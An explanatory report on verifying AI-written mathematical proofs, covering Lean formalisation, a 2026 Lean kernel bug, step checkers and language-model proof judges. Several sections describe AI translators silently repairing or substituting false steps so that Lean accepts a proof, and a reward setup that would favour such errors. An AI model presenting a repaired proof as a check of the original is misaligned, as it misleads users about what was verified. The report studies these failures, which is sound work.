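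That evidence covers only errors that make the theorem false, such as a definition that describes the wrong group, so that the list omits a group that exists. A definition that admits too many groups would only make the theorem easier to prove.

The Lean code may also concern a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI papers released in October with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

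Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

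Code that compiles may still leave the theorem unproved. An author can skip a proof with Lean's keyword "sorry" or declare an axiom that assumes the result. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those from skipped proofs. Code can also change how Lean interprets a familiar-looking statement. To guard against this, a user can write the statement in a separate, trusted file and run a tool called comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, runs it through the kernel again and checks that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

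The same manual distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are designed to mislead the user. It counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, regardless of intent. This is a sensible precaution when a system has searched through many attempts for anything Lean accepts.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof had no gaps or extra axioms, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

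*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the bug in Lean's kernel. Users can define new types of object, and the definition of one type can be nested inside another, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by building an auxiliary type. If a parameter didn't occur in any part of the definition, it dropped out of the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression in that parameter's place and make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

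Lean's normal input route catches such expressions, so only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameter that the kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version that lacked a recent fix for an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both the kernel bug and the nanoda bug.

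Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers had brought little benefit for the resources they use. Storing complete proofs for them takes a lot of memory, which he compared to towing a spare car that also fails when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's proof.

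The developers then added more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that Lean now includes four besides its own kernel, and one command runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote both the checker and this proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

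Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the kernel would matter here only if that proof happened to trigger it. Lean's compiler could also have a bug that affects con-leche when it runs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

To be accepted, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass the official kernel, both of these checkers and several others. For a theorem checked this thoroughly, a bug now seems much less likely than a mistake in the statement.

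### How a proof can change in translation

None of Buzzard's questions concerns the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues describe what usually happens when an AI system turns such an argument into Lean:

1. The system receives the formal theorem and the written argument.
2. It writes a formal proof, using the argument as a guide.
3. Lean checks the formal proof. If Lean rejects it, the system revises it and tries again.

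The process ends when Lean accepts a proof, and nothing compares that proof with the original reasoning. A faithful translation of a false step can never succeed, so the system has to replace the step, as GPT-6 Astra did with the false factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1.

A correct argument can also change when a model translates it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave the same model a proof that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative if A is a symmetric matrix. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. The written proof changes to coordinates in which A has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, so the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of those entries. The Lean proof keeps the original coordinates, multiplies out A², and uses the symmetry of A to write the trace as the sum of the squares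 of all the entries of A.

For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the written proof gives 1² + (−1)² = 2, and the Lean proof gives 0² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. Both proofs are valid, but Lean would not have detected a mistake in the written proof's change of coordinates, because the formal proof doesn't use that step.

### A missing derivative in the Navier–Stokes paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows the same problem in research mathematics. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth periodic function F of two variables with average zero, and a function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The bound in the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

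The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. In both, F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂). If F has bounded derivatives up to order m + 4, the size of each wave is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ weakens this bound by up to m powers of |k|, and recovering φ from F weakens it by one more. This leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum over all k. The Lean proof uses a series with the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative of F.

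The Lean estimate is weaker, because it gives a useful bound only if the extra derivative of F is also bounded. This weaker estimate is enough to prove the blow-up theorem, which Lean has accepted. But the code doesn't certify the lemma as printed, so Lean's acceptance is no evidence for it. The mismatch doesn't show that the paper's proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether it is correct, and the argument with m + 4 derivatives looks sound.

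In another part of the paper, the written proof of an estimate cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation instead, so its estimate includes a quantity that the paper's doesn't.

People who formalise proofs by hand also make such substitutions. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project on sphere packing in which part of the published proof relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalise. The team found a more direct argument and formalised that instead. But the team knew about the change and could tell their readers.

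Formalisation can test a written argument if the people doing it follow the argument's steps. Lee's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to confirm that a proof was correct, and which a team finished in July 2022. The evidence for the argument came both from the team's attempt to follow it and from Lean's acceptance of the result.

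### Wu's method never reads the argument

Wu's method doesn't check a written argument either. Suppose a language model offers this proof of the parallelogram theorem: "The diagonals of a parallelogram are perpendicular, and perpendicular diagonals always bisect each other." Both claims are false. In the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the diagonals point in the directions (2, 1) and (0, 1), which are not perpendicular. A kite has perpendicular diagonals, but usually only one of them bisects the other.

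The prover receives only the hypothesis polynomials and the conclusion. The remainder is zero, and the prover produces the same cofactor identity as before. The result would be the same if the written proof were correct or if there were no written proof.

Wu's method does not take the written argument as input, so a user has little reason to think that the method checked it. In autoformalisation, a user can more easily assume that the proof assistant checked the written argument, because an AI translator receives that argument and returns something that looks like a formal version of it.

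The exception is an argument that is already formal. If a language model offers a cofactor identity as its proof, multiplying out the identity checks the entire argument. Similarly, if a model writes its proof directly in Lean and offers no prose version, Lean checks the entire argument.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about a particular kind of ambiguity, which they illustrate with an imaginary textbook. They summarise the theorem by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

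The textbook takes a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

For p = x₁² + x₂² − n, N is 3, because 0, 1 and 2 are sums of two squares and 3 is not. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. Lean may still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation therefore sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

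The general problem is so hard because polynomial equations in whole numbers can describe the runs of computer programs. For any program, nine unknowns are enough to write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Then N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Suppose we had a device that could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program stops on a given input. We could try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, we would never finish. There is a proof that no other procedure using the device can answer the question for every polynomial either. Definitions that alternate further between "for all" and "there is" lead to even harder questions, and there is no hardest level.

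The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about translation depends on strong assumptions. The translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that the text can't be translated, and it must never be wrong. The conclusion doesn't apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept that an AI translator will have to give that answer in many cases, and they plan to publish designs for trustworthy translators.

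They also assume that a translator has to find out whether N exists, but one could object that translating a claim doesn't require knowing whether it is true. The textbook's author implicitly claims that N exists. A translator can write this claim into the formal version as a separate statement that needs a proof, or as an explicit assumption of the theorem. If the claim is false, the formal version will contain the same false claim, as a faithful translation should. On this view, the hard problem is deciding whether the author is right, and the translator doesn't have to solve it.

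Even if we accept both assumptions, the theorem shows only that no single method works for every polynomial. It doesn't limit how well anyone can check a given text. An author who defines a number as "the smallest n such that…" normally proves that such an n exists, and a checker only has to follow that proof.

The Navier–Stokes example suggests that checking a given text is feasible. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it found the mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told it where to look and that they suspected a problem, so the test doesn't show how often it would find a mismatch unaided or report one that isn't there.

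The examples are therefore the main reason for caution. They show that code may compile even when a definition refers to something that doesn't exist or a proof has little to do with the argument it is supposed to translate.

### When a certified theorem is enough

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore these problems. Many number theory papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally, whatever the 17 million lines of Lean contain. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released the proof as Lean code without a paper, so there was no written argument for anyone to trust by mistake.

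Bastounis and colleagues agree that such results are useful. But they note that mathematicians also hoped a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would provide ideas for other problems, and that few people will look for such ideas in millions of lines of code. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but regards this belief as an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

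A certified theorem is also not enough for someone who wants to reuse part of the proof. Suppose a mathematician needs the lemma from the Navier–Stokes paper for a family of functions whose derivatives are controlled only up to order m + 4. The printed lemma applies but the Lean version doesn't, so the mathematician has to check the printed proof. The Lean version is safe to use where it does apply. The 38 or so OpenAI papers whose code covers only intermediate results need the same care.

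The risk grows when people build libraries from translated texts. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements in one book. A Lean user who examined that book could not find a single statement without a fatal error. This is one person's judgement of one book, but other Lean users also criticised the project. A theorem built on a mistranslated definition has a valid formal proof, but it may not mean what its readers think. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a large formalisation effort would probably do "lasting damage" if done badly.

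Suppose developers train a model by rewarding it whenever another system can turn its written argument into a Lean proof. An argument containing the false factorisation would then earn the full reward, because the translator repairs the mistake. The model would have no reason to avoid false steps that a translator can easily fix. If such arguments are published, later models may also learn from them.

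The clearest case is grading an olympiad solution, which requires checking its steps. The problem's theorem is already known to be true, so a Lean proof of it provides no information about a contestant's solution. A grader who relied on that proof would have to give full marks to every contestant, including those who wrote nothing.

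## Can a model's written solution be checked step by step?

A checker can test a written solution one step at a time by turning each step into a small theorem and sending it to a prover. This finds errors that a Lean proof of the whole theorem would miss. The number of errors it finds depends largely on which facts the prover may use for each step.

### From prose to small theorems

The procedure has four stages:

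1. Split the solution into claims.
2. For each claim, list the premises it cites, which may be assumptions of the problem, earlier claims or known theorems.
3. Translate the claim and its premises into a formal theorem of the form "if these premises hold, so does this claim".
4. Send each of these theorems to a prover.

If the prover proves all the small theorems, no claim relies on a later one, and the last claim is what the problem asked for, then the small theorems together form a proof of the whole theorem that follows the written argument.

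*StepProof* (Hu and Grechuk, 2025) splits proofs into sentences and verifies each one separately. *Safe* (2025) applies the same idea to solutions by language models. When a solution rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the goal. *Safe*'s translator can skip a step because it needs no check or is too hard for Lean, so a solution may pass with some steps unchecked.

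### Global and local checks

A global check asks whether a claim follows from the problem's hypotheses. A local check asks whether it follows from the cited premises alone.

Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and M is the midpoint of BC. A solution includes the step that triangles ABM and ACM are congruent because AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal, and the triangles share the side AM.

The claim is true because, as in the AlphaGeometry example, the triangles have three pairs of equal sides. In a global check, the prover can use the fact that M is the midpoint, so it finds this proof and accepts the step.

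But the solution's reason is invalid because the equal angles are not between the equal sides. The step doesn't cite the fact that M is the midpoint of BC, so a local check doesn't assume it. Let A = (0, 2), B = (−1, 0), C = (1, 0) and M = (1/2, 0). Then AB and AC both have length √5, the angles at B and C are equal, and triangles ABM and ACM share AM. But BM = 3/2 and CM = 1/2, so the triangles are not congruent, and the local check rejects the step.

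An algebraic prover can run both checks. Let A = (0, h), B = (−b, 0), C = (b, 0) and M = (m, 0), which makes AB = AC automatically. If the triangles are congruent, BM² − CM² must be zero, and

(m + b)² − (m − b)² = 4bm.

The midpoint hypothesis is m = 0. In the global check, 4bm is a multiple of the hypothesis polynomial m, so the equation above is a cofactor identity. In the local check, m is a free coordinate, and the remainder 4bm is not the zero polynomial.

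Writers leave many facts unstated, so a local check needs a list of facts that any step may use without citing them. The checker could supply the fact that M lies between B and C and still reject the step, because that fact also holds in the counterexample. Supplying all the problem's hypotheses would make the check global, but supplying none would make it reject many ordinary proofs for not mentioning, say, that a triangle's corners don't lie on one line.

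The earlier experiment with AlphaGeometry2 was a local check of this kind, since a fresh copy of the engine received only the premises and the rule that a step cited.

### Circular arguments and bare assertions

A global check also accepts circular reasoning. Suppose the problem is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal when AB = AC, and a solution argues as follows:

1. Let M be the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM are congruent, because AB = AC, BM = CM and the angles at B and C are equal.
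2. Since the triangles are congruent, the angles at B and C are equal.

Both claims are true, so they pass a global check. Each step also passes a local check, because two sides and the angle between them determine a triangle. But step 1 uses the result of step 2. To find this error, the checker has to record where each premise comes from and reject any loop.

An even shorter solution asserts only the conclusion, "The angles at B and C are equal." A global check accepts this if the prover can prove the theorem by itself. A local check with no premises rejects it because the claim is false for most triangles. But if the solution reads "by the assumptions of the problem, the angles are equal", it cites every hypothesis, and the two checks become the same.

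A better prover makes this problem worse, because a perfect one would accept any list of true statements that ends with the conclusion. The checker therefore also needs a limit on how much a single step may leave out.

Local checks have a different weakness: they accept a valid deduction from a false premise. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error. If a solution miscalculates the sum of two angles of a triangle as 100°, the deduction that the third is 80° is valid, but its conclusion is false. A local check rejects only the calculation, where the mistake was made, while a global check rejects both claims. A grader would probably want both results.

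### Finding the premises

Written proofs often leave out which premises a step uses, so someone has to infer them. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draw a graph with arrows from premises to claims. An ordinary program rejects the graph if it contains a loop or an intermediate claim that nothing later uses. Each claim then becomes a separate Lean lemma that receives only its own premises.

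Lean proofs don't normally work this way. The command "have" introduces an intermediate claim, and the proof of that claim can use everything established before it. StepProof also lets each step use all the earlier ones. The prover can then skip a step that the written proof relies on. In one of Cabral and colleagues' examples, the third claim of a written proof relies on the second. Without the graph, their system proved the third claim from the first, so the second served no purpose.

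The system was tested on 184 undergraduate problems. With the graph, 53.3 per cent of steps passed without an error, compared with 42.8 per cent when each step could use all earlier steps. When the prover failed on a step, the system tried to prove the opposite to find out whether the written claim itself was wrong.

| Result for each step, with the graph | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| no error | 53.3% |
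| faulty translation | 38.9% |
| prover could neither prove nor refute the claim | 5.6% |
| written claim imprecise or wrong | 2.2% |

Most failures therefore came from the translation and did not show whether the written proof was correct.

The graph can also be wrong. If the model omits a premise, the checker may reject a valid step. Mukherjee and colleagues found that good models identify about 90 per cent or more of the premises, but between 14 and 31 per cent of the premises GPT-4o listed were unnecessary. They regard extra premises as harmless because a valid step still passes, but an extra premise can hide a gap. If the model added the midpoint to the list in the isosceles example, the faulty step would pass.

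### Step checkers for geometry

GeoLogic is a small language model that translates each step of another model's solution into a condition, a theorem and a conclusion. In the step "DE is parallel to BC because D and E are the midpoints of AB and AC", the condition is that D and E are those midpoints, and the conclusion is that DE is parallel to BC. Pan, Ma and colleagues pass GeoLogic's output to a symbolic program that has 210 theorems and two modes (*Enhancing the Geometric Problem-Solving Ability of Multimodal LLMs via Symbolic-Neural Integration*, 2025).

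In strict mode, all three parts have to match a valid use of a theorem. This would reject the isosceles step, because no theorem derives congruence from those three facts. But strict mode also requires the right names and order for all the points, which proved difficult to engineer. Fast mode checks only that the objects in the conclusion exist. If a solution claims that DE joins the midpoints of two sides of ABC, the program looks for a segment DE and a triangle ABC in the figure. Fast mode would accept the isosceles step, along with many false claims.

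On their own test set, Pan and colleagues found that GeoLogic's output matched the expected text exactly in 94.16 per cent of cases. They then used it to guide a model that solves geometry problems. The model proposed several versions of each step, the checker removed those that failed, and the program chose one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose at first as the number of versions increased, but with 16 versions it was about the same as with one. Pan and colleagues suggest that the check is too weak, so more wrong versions pass when the model proposes more of them.

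VeriGeo, a system that generates new geometry problems with solutions, checks each step against a figure's coordinates. For example, if a step places three points on one line, the program calculates whether they are collinear, within a small tolerance. It then uses algebra to test whether the problem's conditions and those added by the solution can all be true at once. Finally, a language model checks for unsupported inferences. In *VeriGeo*, Duan, Liu and Xia (2026) gave five language models 450 attempts each. On average, 29 per cent of the attempts passed immediately, 26 per cent passed after a repair, and 45 per cent failed. The share that passed immediately ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini to 54 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

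Like AlphaGeometry's numerical check, the comparison with coordinates covers only one figure. The algebraic test shows only that the conditions are consistent. For example, "ABC is equilateral" is consistent with AB = AC but does not follow from it. In the isosceles example, M would be the midpoint in the figure, so both tests would accept the step, and only the language model could reject the reason given for it.

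In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, by Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025), models write their proofs as lists of theorems from a fixed dictionary, naming the points to which each theorem applies, so no prose has to be translated. A verifier tests whether each theorem's premises follow from the problem or from earlier steps, and whether the whole proof determines the answer. It reports the first error it finds. If a premise is missing, it also lists the facts established so far, and the model tries again.

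The researchers also gave the models five similar problems with complete proofs, along with a shorter dictionary of theorems from similar problems. They tested this on 50 school-level problems from a collection called FormalGeo-7k:

| Model | One attempt, no help | Up to 15 attempts with the verifier | Verifier and similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 72% | 86% |
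| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 88% | 96% |

Given the verifier but no similar problems, o1 found the right numerical answer to 45 of the problems and a valid proof for only 26. A test of the answers alone would have accepted the other 19. Most errors were in the notation, so those 19 didn't necessarily involve bad reasoning. Missing premises were the least common type of error, but they often persisted after feedback.

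*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) lets the model write an outline instead of a complete formal proof. Each step has a label, such as "rewrite", "split" or "induction", and lists the facts it uses. A small trusted program expands each step into exact statements to prove. The program can send these statements to outside solvers but accepts their results only with a certificate. If a statement fails, the model edits only the step that produced it.

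ProofSketcher proved 92.21 per cent of the theorems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and 44.62 per cent of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Its developers describe the experiments only briefly, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the method rather than the language model. The system also starts from a formal theorem, so these results don't show that it could check a proof written in prose. One advantage is that each repaired step replaces the old one in the outline, so a reader can see which argument the program has accepted.

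### Why a translator has to preserve mistakes

Translators that silently repair whole proofs, as in Bastounis and colleagues' examples, may be designed to do so. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalising whole proofs, includes an instruction to prove a step "some other way" if it doesn't translate directly. This behaviour defeats the purpose of a step checker, because the user concludes that the original step was right when only its replacement was checked.

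*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight translation systems preserve mistakes when they translate written steps into Lean. A language model put a subtle mistake into a copy of each of 12,784 steps from solutions that people had judged correct. The systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translator had almost certainly removed the mistake. The main uncertainty is whether the altered steps were really wrong, and three other language models judged that 97.8 per cent of them were.

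In one step, which assumed that 3ˣ = 5, the researchers had changed a correct value of 45 to 51. When the translation system Kimina translated the altered step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem was vacuously true. When Kimina translated the original version, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

All four systems trained specifically for translation repaired many steps. Goedel, which translated correct steps best, also made the most repairs on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer repairs.

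### LeanSide and 137 student proofs

LeanSide is a step checker for students who don't know Lean. One language model splits a student's proof into claims, and another writes a Lean statement for each claim without trying to prove it. A separate prover starts work only after the statements are written. This order reduces the translator's incentive to change a claim into something easier to prove. The system also translates each Lean statement back into English and displays the translation beside the student's own words.

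*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 students from a university linear algebra course, who submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct. Another 57 contained at least one wrong step, and the other 24 were correct but incomplete.

LeanSide seldom accepted a wrong or incomplete proof. But it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and four as incomplete, so it misjudged more than a quarter of them. In some cases, the prover failed because the student had used an unusual method. In others, the student had left out something a human reader would infer. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the translator might treat them as ordinary numbers. With this error rate, a failed check is a reason for a person to look at the step, but not enough reason to take marks off.

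The proofs contained 1,038 correct steps and 117 wrong ones. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of the correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the wrong ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the translator had fixed a small mistake despite instructions to preserve mistakes. For instance, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and then multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejects such a statement as meaningless, so the translator revises it until Lean accepts it, and the easiest revision is to correct the mistake. It would be better for the system to report that the step has no meaning as written.

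Students often found these mistakes by comparing their own words with the English version on the screen. But three times they missed a mistranslation, usually because LeanSide had marked the step green, and wasted time on other parts of the proof.

LeanSide gives the prover all the problem's hypotheses for every claim, so its check is global, and the study found the expected weaknesses. One student had a step verified and later discovered that it was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. In another case, the prover had used the final conclusion to justify a step. Some students wrote the conclusion as their last step without an argument, which the prover could supply for simpler problems.

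To detect such gaps, the researchers prepared a library of lemmas for each problem and labelled those that match steps the course expects students to write. If the prover needs more than one labelled lemma for a single claim, LeanSide warns the student about a large jump. If it needs more than two to complete the whole proof, LeanSide treats the proof as incomplete. This works for a homework problem with a known solution, but nobody has a list of expected steps for a new theorem.

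### What resists splitting

Some parts of a proof aren't simple claims, so the checker has to do more than translate them.

"Without loss of generality, let AB ≤ AC" assumes that swapping B and C leaves the problem unchanged, which the checker has to prove separately. This symmetry holds if the problem mentions only the triangle and the midpoint of BC, but not if the problem also includes a point P on AB with AP = AB/3, because the swap would move P to AC. A translator that treats the phrase as an ordinary assumption leaves the case AB > AC unproved. LeanSide accepts any assumption a student introduces, so it could find this gap only when it puts the whole proof together.

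When a solution says "similarly", the checker has to repeat an earlier argument with different letters. For example, a solution might use AB = AC and the midpoint M of BC to show that AM is perpendicular to BC, then say that BN is similarly perpendicular to AC, where N is the midpoint of AC. The repeated argument would need BA = BC, which the problem doesn't give. A global check would also reject this claim, because it is usually false. But if BN were perpendicular to AC for some other reason in the problem, only repeating the argument would expose the mistake.

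A proof by cases must show that the cases cover every possibility. A solution that covers only acute and obtuse triangles leaves out right triangles, even if each of its claims is correct. The checker must also prevent one case from using another's assumptions. If every step can use everything before it, the obtuse case inherits the assumption that the triangle is acute, and any claim follows from that contradiction. ProofSketcher avoids both problems by splitting on a condition and its negation and proving each case separately.

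A new construction needs a proof that the constructed object exists. The following argument about an arbitrary triangle ABC lacks one: "Draw the line through A that bisects the angle at A and meets BC at a right angle, and call the meeting point M. Triangles ABM and ACM have equal angles at A, right angles at M and a common side AM, so they are congruent and AB = AC." Every later step is valid if the line exists, but most triangles have no such line. A local check that takes the construction for granted would accept the proof, while a global check would reject it because AB = AC is false for most triangles.

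Skipped steps are difficult to check because a proof step has no natural size. Cabral and colleagues point out that 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 could be one step or two, so their test allows several correct graphs for the same proof. A checker could limit the prover's time or the theorems it may use, but some steps that are hard for a prover may be easy for a reader. For example, LeanSide's students were sometimes certain of a step that Lean could not verify. How much detail a proof needs also depends on the reader, since a specialist may accept a line that would lose marks in an exam.

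A proof's author can avoid much of this guesswork by writing for the checker. Hu and Grechuk found that small manual changes to the wording of proofs improved StepProof's results. A language model could number its claims, list the premises of each one and state its cases explicitly. The checker would then not have to infer the argument's structure, although it would still have to translate each claim correctly.

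## How reliable are language models as judges of written proofs?

The best model judges tested in 2025 and 2026 agree with expert graders on olympiad proofs roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the time. They do worse on university-level proofs, and most of them are more likely to accept a wrong proof than to reject a correct one.

People use language models as judges mainly because nothing else can read so much prose. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, expects graders to keep working in natural language until formal verification covers the breadth of research mathematics. Some research systems already depend on such judges. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes a proof in prose, checks it for errors and revises it. In one project, AI screened 700 problems listed as open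 in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, and human experts then evaluated the results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the experts counted 13 problems as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

### What a judge receives and returns

Every judge receives the problem and the solution to be graded. It may also receive a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each part of the argument. It returns a score (often from 0 to 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad), a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", or a separate verdict for each step.

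The same judge can give different verdicts on the same proof, so many systems ask several times. They can accept a proof if most verdicts are favourable, or only if all are. Another safeguard is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the errors the judge reports are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs, and uses meta-verification to reduce the number of invented objections.

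The judges' accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave the same judges three different prompts. The prompt that demanded a strict check of every step made the judges reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points.

It is less clear how much a reference solution helps. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found almost no effect when judges only had to decide whether a proof was correct. When judges scored proofs from 0 to 7, a reference solution and marking scheme together helped most models, but some small ones did worse with them. A reference can also bias a judge against other approaches. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that in a university course on proofs, the model sometimes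 gave students lower marks because their approach differed from the instructor's.

### Agreement with expert graders

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 olympiad problems, each graded by a human expert. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort these solutions into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. OpenAI's o3 did best, putting 54.0 per cent in the right category. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

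In a separate test, their judge's average grades for 14 models followed the human averages closely, with a correlation of 0.93 on the harder problems. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, so a judge can rank models well and still grade individual proofs unreliably. This judge also had reference solutions and grading guidelines.

Newer models have beaten the 2025 scores, but on an easier test. Grayzel gave judges the reference solutions and asked only whether each solution deserved at least 6 points out of 7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, agreed with the human graders on 87.3 per cent of the 1,000 solutions. A judge that failed every solution would have agreed with them on 65.9 per cent. The model failed about 19 per cent of the solutions that humans passed, and passed about 10 per cent of those that humans failed.

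More expensive judges were no better at this task. On a sample of 200 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans 85.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1 per cent over four runs at about a hundredth of the price.

Thirteen former olympiad contestants and finalists graded the 5,062 model-written proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. Two of them graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4 per cent of these, which provides a human baseline. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3 per cent of the time with one attempt and 90.8 per cent with a majority vote over five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that models judge proofs as well as people do. But on 560 solutions to university-level competition problems, GPT-5 matched the human verdict only 83.6 per cent of the time.

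Harder tests give more reason for caution. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 888 model-written proofs from undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. GPT-5.5 rejected 21 per cent of the valid proofs and accepted 27 per cent of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 4 per cent of the valid proofs but accepted 62 per cent of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller judge model gave inconsistent verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

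Language models also have difficulty awarding partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70 under ordinary grading methods. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were on average 1.4 points too high out of 7. The sample is small, but unlike in the larger collections, the researchers knew where the errors were.

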